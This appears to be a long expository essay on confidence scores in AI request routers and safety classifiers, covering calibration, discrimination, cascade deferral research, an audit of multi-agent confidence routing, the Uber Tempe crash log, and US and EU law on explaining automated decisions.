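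A rain forecast justifies carrying an umbrella because of the forecaster's record on other days. Similarly, a router's score of 0.90 can be read as a probability only if it has been checked against labelled requests of a similar kind, scored by the same version at a similar base rate. If the true probability is 0.08, the expected cost of blocking the request is $27.60, and no one could detect the error from that record alone.

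## Why a calibrated score can still route badly

Readers of a log use a confidence score in three ways. They treat it as a probability, which requires calibration. They use it to tell risky requests from safe ones, or hard from easy, which requires discrimination, the ability to rank true cases above false ones. They also take it as a reason for the chosen path, which makes sense only if that path was likely to give a better result than the alternative. A calibrated score may not discriminate at all, and a score that is calibrated and discriminates may still not show which requests would benefit from another path.

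### Calibrated but unable to rank

The router in the previous section that logged 0.67 every time was perfectly calibrated, but its scores didn't separate correct decisions from incorrect ones. A safety classifier that logs the base rate for every request has the same problem. If 1% of requests are harmful and every request scores 0.01, the router will flag either everything or nothing, wherever the operator sets the threshold.

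The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, exposes the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)$$

Here $S^+$ is the score of the true case and $S^-$ the score of the false one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The constant classifier gives both requests in every pair the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

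AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier that gave every harmful request 0.02 and every harmless one 0.01 would have an AUROC of 1. Its scores would be useless as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.015 would route every request correctly. Recalibration could fix those scores, but it couldn't help a classifier that gives every request the same score, because equal scores stay equal after recalibration.

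Some real scores are nearly as uninformative as the constant one. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested routing by token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The average entropy of the small model it tested was close to zero for both right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them.

### Chow's rule and the second model

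The classical rule for uncertain cases is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970 and applies to a classifier that may decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $d$, the classifier should decline when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) < 1 - d$$

In other words, it should decline when its chance of being wrong is greater than $d$. In the previous section's example, a review cost $2 and wrongly blocking a customer cost $30. Declining costs 1/15 as much as an error, so the router should ask for a review whenever its confidence is below about 0.93.

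Chow's rule assumes that declining always costs the same. When a router declines to use a small model, however, a large model takes over, and the large model can also be wrong. Here are three invented requests with each model's probability of answering correctly:

| Request | Small model | Large model | Gain from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
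| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

A might be a difficult calculus problem, and B a question about an email that neither model has seen. If the router logs only the small model's confidence, A and B look identical in the log, although the large model helps a great deal with A and hardly at all with B. With a threshold of 0.50, the router sends B to the large model and misses the much larger gain on C. No other threshold solves this, because any threshold that escalates C also escalates B. This can happen even when all the probabilities in the table are perfectly calibrated.

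Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for this choice. If $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(x)$ are the probabilities that the small and the large model answer request $x$ correctly, the router should escalate when

$$q_2(x) - q_1(x) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of calling the large model, in units of accuracy. With $c = 0.10$, the operator is willing to pay for the large model if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 points. The router should then escalate A and C but not B.

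The team also proved that the small model's confidence is enough if ranking requests by $q_1$ gives the same order as ranking them by $q_1 - q_2$. This holds, for example, when the large model is equally accurate on every request. Chow's rule covers the special case in which the large model is always right. The same condition applies to a safety router that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. Its score is enough if the reviewers are about equally reliable on all requests, but they may not be. A reviewer can recognise a request for malware, yet be no better than the classifier at guessing whether a question about a lethal dose comes from a nurse.

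Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three failures of confidence-based routing with image classifiers. In one experiment, the larger model had trained on all the dog pictures in a dataset but only a small fraction of the others. Routing by the smaller model's confidence sent the larger model many pictures without dogs. In another, the team randomly relabelled the training images in some classes. Neither model could do better than chance on those classes, so escalating them wasted computation. In the third, some classes were rare in training but common in the test, and the larger model classified them more accurately than the smaller one.

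A router could avoid these failures by also using the large model's confidence, but calling that model on every request would cancel the saving. The team instead trained a small network to predict the gain from calling the large model, using only the small model's output. This network did better than plain confidence in all three situations, although it overfitted its training examples in one version of the dog experiment. When the larger model was a good generalist, plain confidence did about as well, which helps explain why this simple rule is so popular.

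Later work with language models fits this theory. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) compared routing by a small model's confidence with random routing in four languages. On Belebele, a reading test where the large models were 26 to 33 points more accurate, routing by confidence consistently beat random routing. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a harder exam, its results were close to those of random routing. The large models failed on most of those questions too, so many of the low-confidence questions were probably like request B.

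For the same reason, the most uncertain requests may not be the best ones to escalate. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that the large model helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty. Its routing policy, which escalates moderately uncertain problems but not the most uncertain ones, beat the best alternative by 0.29 to 4.36 percentage points. The test had only 280 problems per small model, so the smallest gain amounts to less than one problem.

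The size of an error matters as well as its probability. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model picked the best of several answers, and a router could escalate to a more reliable judgement when the model preferred its pick by a small margin. The model erred less often when the margin was large, but those errors were larger. The two effects almost cancelled out, so the correlation between the margin and the benefit of escalating was only -0.033. With 10% of prompts escalated, routing by margin achieved a quality score of 0.785, the same as random routing, while a perfect choice of prompts would have achieved 0.814.

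A router can also predict the gain directly. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes a translation router, RouteLMT, that estimates how much the large model would improve on the small model's translation. A log of that estimate would distinguish A from B.

### The Argonne audit

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, measured calibration, discrimination and routing on the same logs. Their preprint, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has not been through peer review. The system they audited has several AI agents discuss a problem, and its router decides which agent speaks next:

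1. Each agent privately submits an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The router gives the turn to the agent with the highest confidence. If there is a tie, the agent that comes first wins.
3. That agent writes a public message with an answer, which the other agents can read in later rounds.

In the main setting, three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b worked on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. They produced 23,391 usable private answers with a mean confidence of 79%, but only 52% were correct. The scores were still somewhat useful for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72.

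The team recalibrated the scores by isotonic regression and tested the result on held-out problems. ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.008, while AUROC stayed at 0.72. The change matters a lot to anyone who reads a threshold as a probability. Before recalibration, only 59% of the answers scoring at least 0.7 were correct, compared with 91% afterwards. However, the share of all answers that reached 0.7 fell from 75% to 14%. Isotonic regression keeps the order of the scores apart from new ties, so an operator could have selected much the same answers by raising the threshold on the raw scores.

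The scores barely helped in choosing the next speaker. The most confident agent had a correct answer in 49.7% of turns, compared with 49.0% for a randomly chosen agent. Even a perfect router would have reached only 54.9%, because the agents were usually all correct or all wrong. When a turn had both correct and wrong answers, the correct one had the higher confidence score in about 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

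That is much lower than the overall AUROC of 0.72, which also compares answers to different problems. A score can do well on those comparisons by being higher on easy problems than on hard ones, which doesn't help choose between three answers to the same problem. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict which answers were correct. Its AUROC was 0.81, but it picked a correct answer in only 49.9% of turns. Its most useful input was the discussion round number, which is the same for every agent in a turn.

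They then repeated the audit with Google's Gemma model and with biology questions. The last two columns show how often the chosen agent's private answer was correct:

| Setting | AUROC (raw scores) | ECE before and after recalibration | Highest confidence | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 0.721 | 0.278 → 0.008 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss, biology | 0.637 | 0.167 → 0.023 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
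| Gemma, biology | 0.537 | 0.438 → 0.008 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 0.440 | 0.443 → 0.001 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

In all three additional settings, choosing the most confident agent was worse than choosing at random. The preprint gives no confidence intervals for these settings, so the 3.7-point difference for gpt-oss on biology may be noise. The Gemma differences, 5.6 and 11.2 points, are less likely to be noise.

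Gemma's mathematics scores had the lowest ECE of all after recalibration, although their raw ranking was the worst. The recalibrated scores lay close to 0.49, the share of Gemma's answers that were correct. Recalibration had thus turned a misleading score into something close to the constant classifier, which is safe to read as a probability but gives almost no information about whether a particular answer is correct.

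The audit also found that, in the main setting, the logged answer differed from the one the agent gave in public in 20.4% of 9,436 pairs. Of the changed answers, 62% matched nothing that the agent could see in the discussion. In one turn, three agents submitted the answers 27, 24 and 30, each with a confidence of 78. The tie rule happened to pick the agent that had submitted the correct answer, 27, but that agent then announced 24. The group recovered in the next round.

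A language model decided whether two answers were equivalent, and two other models judged that 26–27% of pairs differed. Changing the private answer lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in the main setting but raised it by 0.9 to 12.2 points in the others, so forcing agents to keep their private answers would not necessarily help. But readers of the log should know that the score applies to the private answer.

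These results don't show that confidence scores fail in cost routers. The audited router chose among answers to the same problem from copies of the same model, while a cost router chooses between a weaker and a stronger model and can benefit from a score that only separates easy problems from hard ones. The agents also stated their confidence in words, whereas most safety classifiers compute a score. The team didn't rerun the discussions with recalibrated scores.

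In any router that picks the highest score, recalibrating all the scores with the same order-preserving map can't change the winner unless it creates a tie. The mismatch between logged and public answers can occur in any system that scores one answer and then generates another, such as a router that scores a short draft and then asks for a full reply. It can't occur if the router scores only the request.

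### Saving money with a bounded loss

Confidence routing often saves money, and calibration is part of the reason. If the small model's calibrated confidence is $q_1$, escalating a request can raise the chance of a correct answer by at most $1 - q_1$. At a confidence of 0.95, even a perfect large model would add only 5 percentage points. At 0.40, the gain could be 60 points or nothing. High confidence is therefore a good reason to keep the small model's answer, but low confidence is a much weaker reason to escalate. In a benchmark that Moslem and Kelleher summarise, small models matched large ones on the 20% of queries where they were most confident.

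Calibration also matters when a router compares the scores of two models, because one may be more overconfident than the other. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) routed questions between an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA based on the difference in their confidence. Calibrated scores gave higher accuracy than raw ones on every dataset, whatever share of questions went to the small model. On an image benchmark where the small model was already well calibrated, recalibration made almost no difference.

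Some routers use confidence scores to switch models partway through an answer. STEER, the method in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025), hands individual reasoning steps to a larger model when the small model's confidence drops, and it worked with two families of models. STEER called the larger model more often in solutions that turned out wrong. The paper interprets this as a sign that STEER identifies difficult problems, but a router that spends money on problems the larger model can't solve would show the same pattern.

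The strongest evidence for bounded losses comes from Wang and colleagues, whose work on stated confidence also includes a routing test. They chose the threshold with a statistical certificate:

1. Both models answer a set of calibration questions with known answers.
2. For each of 102 possible thresholds, the software counts the questions on which the router would keep a wrong answer from the small model although the large model was right.
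3. From each count it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of such losses. The limits are strict enough that all 102 hold together with at least 95% probability.
4. The router uses the lowest threshold whose limit is within the operator's tolerance, for instance 2%.

The counts in step 2 depend on both models, so the certificate uses information that isn't in the small model's confidence score. It also works with uncalibrated scores, although the router has to send more questions to the large model if the score ranks them badly. The certificate requires a safety margin, so with about 2,400 calibration questions and a tolerance of 2%, a threshold qualifies only if its observed loss rate is at most about 1.1%.

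Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,828 mathematics questions, half of them for calibration, with Qwen3-8B as the small model and Qwen3.7-Flash as the large one. They trained the small model with four reinforcement-learning methods, each with and without their extra round of confidence training. These are the results for a tolerance of 2%:

| Method | ECE without extra training | Sent to the large model, without → with | Large-model tokens saved, without → with |
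|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 45.9% → 39.2% | 23.3% → 36.1% |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 43.1% → 36.3% | 27.1% → 42.1% |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 98.7% → 51.2% | 0.6% → 33.1% |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 82.9% → 33.3% | 5.6% → 43.5% |

Accuracy was between 82.4% and 83.3% in all eight cases, compared with 82.6% when every question went to the large model. Routing could slightly beat the large model because the small one was sometimes right when the large one was wrong. The savings don't account for running the small model, which has to answer every question first.

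Without the extra training, DCPO had the lowest ECE of the four methods, but its router sent 82.9% of the questions to the large model. ReDoubt had a higher ECE and sent only 43.1%. This is probably because DCPO's model gave its most common confidence value to about 59% of its answers on average, and a threshold can only keep or escalate all answers with the same value together. Raising the tolerance from 1% to 2% didn't change the share of questions that DCPO's router sent to the large model.

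Like a calibration check, the certificate holds only for similar questions and the same models, and only on average, so nearly all the losses could fall on one kind of question. The routing test covered only mathematics, the subject the small model had trained on. In a related test, the model declined to answer when its confidence was low, and the certificate had to keep the error rate among its answers below 20%. On general reasoning tasks outside mathematics, none of the five training methods in that test could certify any answers, even though the team set the thresholds with examples from those tasks. With the extra training, the model could answer between 17% and 23% of the questions, while a perfect ranking of its answers would have allowed 54.5%.

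## Whether a score or a record explains a decision

Suppose the 0.90 in the invented record passes every test described so far. It is calibrated on recent traffic, it ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, and the restricted model is the better path for most requests like this one. The log still may not explain why the nurse's question about a painkiller went to that model, because a record of a decision doesn't necessarily include the reasons for it.

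### Four statements about one decision

A company that wants to answer her could offer at least four kinds of statement, and people call all of them explanations:

| Statement | Question it answers | Example for the nurse's request |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What happened? | The classifier gave the request 0.90, the threshold was 0.80, and the router chose the restricted model. |
| Explanation | Why this path and not another? | The request went to the restricted model instead of the usual one because it asked for a maximum dose. |
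| Justification | Why was the path right? | Enough questions about maximum doses come from people planning an overdose that caution is worth the inconvenience. |
| Counterfactual | What change would have altered the path? | If she had asked for the usual dose, the request would have scored 0.42 and gone to the usual model. |

A decision can have a correct explanation and still be unjustified, as when a classifier flags a question about killing a mosquito because it contains the word "kill". A classifier could also make the right decision for a bad reason, such as flagging a genuine request for malware only because the user typed it in capital letters. Anyone who knew that reason would expect the next malware request, typed normally, to get through.

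A rule can also be justified even if it gives the wrong result in some cases. The company might show that restricting all requests scored above 0.80 prevents more harm than it causes, and still agree that this nurse should have had an ordinary answer. The evidence for the rule would be its benefits and harms across many requests, which would not show what the classifier reacted to in hers.

### Contrastive questions

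*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, surveys work in philosophy and psychology on what people want when they ask why something happened. It concludes that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the other. The literature calls the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that a good answer must name a causal difference, meaning a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the history of the foil. Whether an answer meets this condition depends on the foil, as an example in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) shows. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation if the alternative was drinking nothing, but not if the alternative was tea, because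 tea would also have quenched his thirst.

The nurse's question has several foils, and each needs different information:

- *Why the restricted model and not the usual one?* The score was above 0.80.
- *Why the restricted model and not a block?* The score was below a second threshold, perhaps 0.95, which the record may not include.
- *Why my request and not my colleague's?* Something in the two texts differed, and a score doesn't identify it.
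- *Why today and not last week?* The operator may have changed the threshold or the classifier in between, in which case the text of the request is irrelevant.

Lipton also argued that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones. As *Explainable AI* (2017) summarises the point, one needs to understand only the difference between two cases, not most of the event's causes. So even if the classifier has billions of parameters, the company doesn't have to describe the whole computation to the nurse, only what separated her request from one that would have gone through.

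*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could handle them even if they were. But Ruben and defenders of the contrastive account agree that a causal explanation has to cite causes, and the argument that a confidence score doesn't explain a decision relies on little more than that.

Miller keeps the foil separate from the counterfactual. The foil is the other outcome, here the usual model. The counterfactual is the situation without the cause, here the same request without the word "maximum". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactuals to people affected by automated decisions. They had three aims, which were to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next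 time. For a router with a single threshold, finding a counterfactual means solving a small search problem:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x') < t$$

Here $x$ is the original request, $x'$ a changed version, $s$ the score, $t$ the threshold and $d$ a measure of how much has changed. Choosing $d$ is fairly easy for a loan application made up of numbers, but harder for text. Replacing "maximum" with "usual" and adding "I am a nurse" are both small edits, and either might bring the score below 0.80. The first edit helps her understand the decision and the second may help her next time, but neither shows that the decision was wrong, which she would have to show to contest it. The second edit would also help an attacker just as much, because anyone can type "I am a nurse".

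### The argument against the score

The case against treating a logged score as an explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a routing decision names what made the difference between the chosen path and the alternative.
2. A confidence score measures how strongly the classifier responded to a request, but does not identify what it responded to.
3. Two requests can get the same score for unrelated reasons.
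4. Therefore the score does not explain why either request took its path.

Suppose a novelist writes, "In chapter nine, Clara prepares the poison in her greenhouse. Describe how she does it." The nurse writes, "What is the maximum dose of morphine for a patient weighing 60 kg?" Both requests score 0.90 and go to the restricted model. An engineer then changes a few words at a time and runs the same classifier again, with these invented results:

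| Request | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist's | "prepares the poison" becomes "hides the poison" | 0.25 |
| Novelist's | "In chapter nine" deleted | 0.93 |
| Nurse's | "maximum" becomes "usual" | 0.42 |
| Nurse's | "for a patient weighing 60 kg" deleted | 0.94 |

The classifier reacted to instructions for making poison in one request and to an upper limit for a dangerous drug in the other. Yet both log entries record 0.90, 0.80 and restricted model, and they differ only in their identifiers and times. Since matching entries can have different explanations, a reader can't work out the explanation from the entry alone.

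The first premise should allow for causes that only make a difference together. Suppose the operator restricts a request if it scores at least 0.80 *or* if it mentions a drug on a list, and morphine is on the list. The nurse's request meets both conditions. If it met only one, it would still go to the restricted model, so neither condition made the difference by itself, but an explanation should mention both. Changing the premise in this way doesn't make the score a better explanation. A log entry with only the 0.90 would now also mislead readers, who would assume that a lower score would have been enough for an ordinary answer.

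The second premise is true of a classifier with one output, such as "harmful", but less true when the score belongs to a specific label. The nurse learns more from a score of 0.90 for "self-harm" than from 0.90 for "harmful", and some providers return a category with each refusal for this reason. The premise is false for very narrow signals. If a router only checks whether a prompt exceeds 4,000 words, the cause of its decision is clear from its output. A reader can infer the reason for a decision from a score only if every request that could get that score would get it for the same reason.

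An auditor who reads the nurse's request alongside the score of 0.90 can guess that the dose was the problem. Such guesses are often right, but two results from earlier sections show how they go wrong. An image signal in the vLLM router placed medical X-rays closer to semiconductors than to medicine, which nobody would have guessed from the pictures. And when researchers gave the first version of Llama Guard a blank response to judge, its score depended heavily on the user's prompt, so an auditor looking for the cause in the response would not have found it.

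The third premise can be shown without the invented nurse. A score with two decimals has 101 possible values, so a router that handles a million requests a day gives each value to about 9,900 of them on average, and it is very unlikely that all 9,900 scores have the same cause. In LiteLLM's complexity scorer, reasoning phrases and technical terms carry the same weight, so a prompt with full marks only for reasoning phrases and a prompt with full marks only for technical terms both score 0.25. Both leave the SIMPLE tier, which ends at 0.15.

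The argument works for the common case of a single score from a trained classifier, as long as the conclusion is about the score alone. It doesn't show that the score played no part in the decision.

### Objections

The statement "0.90 exceeded 0.80" does explain something, because the router compared the two numbers and would have sent the request to the usual model if the score had been 0.79. For some readers, that is enough. If the operator lowered the threshold from 0.92 to 0.80 on Monday, the score and the two thresholds fully explain why a request that passed last week went to the restricted model this week. An engineer testing whether the router follows its configuration also needs nothing more.

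For the nurse, though, the comparison doesn't explain why her request scored 0.90. She already knows that the router treated her request as risky, and "your score was above the threshold" tells her little more than that. The objector can reply that every explanation stops somewhere and that asking for one more step is arbitrary, but where it makes sense to stop depends on what the person already knows.

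The comparison can also be true without determining the router's choice, for instance when the vLLM router chooses by priority or LiteLLM keeps a session pinned to its first model.

A stronger objection is that some routers decide by adding up points, so the itemised score is the calculation itself. In LiteLLM's sample, for example, two items account for the whole score of -0.15. When the log of such a router contains the items, the second premise is false and the argument fails.

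Even so, the explanation also depends on which other tier the result is compared with. Suppose a prompt gets full marks for code (0.30), reasoning phrases (0.25) and technical terms (0.25), and nothing else. Its total of 0.80 puts it in the REASONING tier, which starts at 0.60. All three items were necessary to put it there rather than in a lower tier, because removing any one would leave a total of at most 0.55. But any one of them would have been enough to keep the prompt out of SIMPLE, since each exceeds the 0.15 boundary by itself. A log that contains the items and both boundaries supports both explanations, but the total alone supports neither.

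This defence doesn't automatically apply to neural classifiers. Software can estimate how much each word of a request contributed to a neural network's score, but someone has to test whether the estimate matches what the network did. Some developers instead build routers whose calculations are simple enough to log directly.

The most ambitious objection is that a complete record lets the operator produce an explanation on demand. If she has kept the full request, the classifier version and the settings, she can rerun the decision with changes, as the engineer did for the novelist and the nurse. This objection is largely right. Reruns produce counterfactuals, which are the best evidence of what made the difference. They can also correct a plausible guess. In the invented table, deleting the patient's weight raised the nurse's score, so a reader who thought that the clinical detail looked suspicious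 would have been wrong about the direction of its effect.

But the record only provides material for such an experiment, and an engineer still has to choose the changes and interpret the results. A 20-word request has over a million subsets of words that could be deleted, and many of those deletions leave nonsense. When a score falls after a deletion, the missing word may have affected the score, or the classifier may have reacted to the broken sentence. Some guards also give slightly different scores for the same request each time they run.

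Few real logs are complete enough for an operator to reproduce a decision. They often omit the text of the request, and an operator can't rerun a classifier that its provider has withdrawn.

### The Tempe crash

A fatal accident provides a real test of how far a detailed record can go. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software classified the woman:

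| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | radar detects her |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and next lane | |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | |
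| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | detects an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |

The software worked somewhat like a router. It assigned a class, the class influenced the path it predicted, and the prediction determined whether the car would brake.

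The log settled several questions about the crash. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, so a failure to detect her did not cause the crash. The software reported no sensor or system failures on the trip. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The software kept predicting that a woman walking across the road would stand still or move along the next lane because of its design, which Uber had to describe to the investigators. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The design also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software could predict such a crossing only if it classified the object continuously as a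 pedestrian. The published timeline contains no confidence scores. Scores might have shown how uncertain each label was, but not that the software stopped using the earlier positions when the label changed.

Explaining the final second also required a description of the design. Uber's software held back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to verify the hazard or let the employee take over. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would only sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The log could not show whether this design was justified. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay out of concern about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. The NTSB found that the rule against braking hard just to soften a crash had increased the risks of testing on public roads.

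The log records that the car slowed from 44.6 to 43.8 miles per hour between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before the impact. It was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, and the software had made that plan 3.6 seconds before the impact. The woman was getting close to the car's lane at the time, so a reader of this log entry could easily conclude that the software had begun to respond to her.

Investigators needed other evidence to understand what the employee did. She told them she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the software's status, but the tablet's data showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for about five of the last six seconds, and a streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Records are often more useful for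 ruling out a false account than for supplying the true one. For example, a router's log can rule out a risky request as the reason someone was sent to a weaker model if it shows that a session pin was the cause.

Video can also mislead. The woman first appears in the forward-facing footage about two seconds before the impact, so the crash looks almost unavoidable for a human driver. Four nights later, police placed an officer in similar dark clothing at the same spot. Another officer, driving the same car slowly, could see that officer from 637 feet away.

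Two simulations tested whether other software would have prevented the crash. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, tested its own collision-avoidance system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car would have avoided her, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Uber reran the accident with a later version of its software, from September 2018. That version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

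Uber had changed several things in that software, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved her life. A car travelling at 44 miles per hour can stop within 88 metres by braking at less than 3 metres per second squared, while Uber's definition of an emergency started at 7. The new emergency rules therefore probably made no difference in the simulation, leaving the better classification and the better prediction of her path as possible explanations. Uber would have had to rerun the old software with one change at a time to separate those two. Both companies also had an interest in the results of their own simulations.

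The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. This is consistent with the software's timeline, since the employee's distraction explains why no human braked and the software's design explains why the car didn't. The agency does not assign blame, because its regulations exclude rights and liabilities from an investigation. Its report therefore separates causes from fault, much as an explanation of a routing decision is separate from a justification.

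### Regulation B and the qualifying score

American credit law has dealt for decades with scores given as reasons for decisions. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a 1976 legislative history, which argued that applicants should be told, for instance, that they hadn't lived in the area long enough, not just that they didn't meet the lender's standards.

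Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulation's text, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, states that telling an applicant she failed to achieve a qualifying score is not sufficient. "Your score was 580 and we require 620" would therefore not be a sufficient reason, even though it accurately records the last step of the decision.

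The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to be factors that the lender's system actually scored. The lender must disclose them even when the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A lender may therefore have to explain a decision without having to justify it. The lender also does not have to say how a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

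To choose the reasons, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. It may also compare them with the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as these invented figures show:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 24 |
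| Income | 30 | 36 | 50 |

The applicant lost the most points on residence when compared with people who just passed (12 against 6), but on income when compared with everyone (20 against 14). Both comparisons are legal, and they answer different contrastive questions. She probably wants to know why she was rejected when others narrowly got through, and the first comparison is closer to answering that.

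The commentary also covers decisions with several stages. If the score alone led to the rejection, the reasons must come from the score, and if the applicant passed that stage but a human reviewer rejected her, they must come from the review. If her score was borderline and the reviewer then rejected her, the reasons must come from both. To meet a similar standard, a router that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers would need to log which stage decided each case.

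Regulation B still contains this rule. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on rejection notices, one of them about decisions by complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but these were only guidance, so the regulation did not change. In 2026 the CFPB amended the regulation through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which covers indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. According to *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the amendments took effect on July 21 and none of them concerns the reasons in rejection notices. The rule applies only to credit, so it does not require a chatbot company to explain its routing.

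### European law on explanations and logs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more kinds of decisions. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a solely automated decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. Sending one question to a weaker model would rarely qualify, though automatically closing someone's account might.

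The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain data about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score and the other information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision they were supposed to explain.

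An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals behind those values. He also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the firm was telling the truth.

The Court of Justice instead held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm *actually applied* to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. For a router, this means that giving a user the complete decision record would not count as an explanation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues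 had proposed. It added that the firm must explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it had sent her.

The Court reasons from the purpose of an explanation, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision. A formula they can't follow doesn't help them do that. However, the recipient can hardly check a short explanation, a problem the expert's longer list was meant to solve. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the judgment requires it to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

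The EU's AI Act puts records and explanations in separate articles. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the provider and the organisation using the system monitor it. For most systems, the article doesn't list particular fields, and it doesn't mention reasons. Article 86 covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. That person has the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

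So an employer could log every score and threshold of a system that sorts job applications, as Article 12 envisages, and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant the main elements of the decision. Most chatbot routers fall outside both articles because they aren't high-risk systems under the Act, but a router inside a hiring or credit system could be covered.

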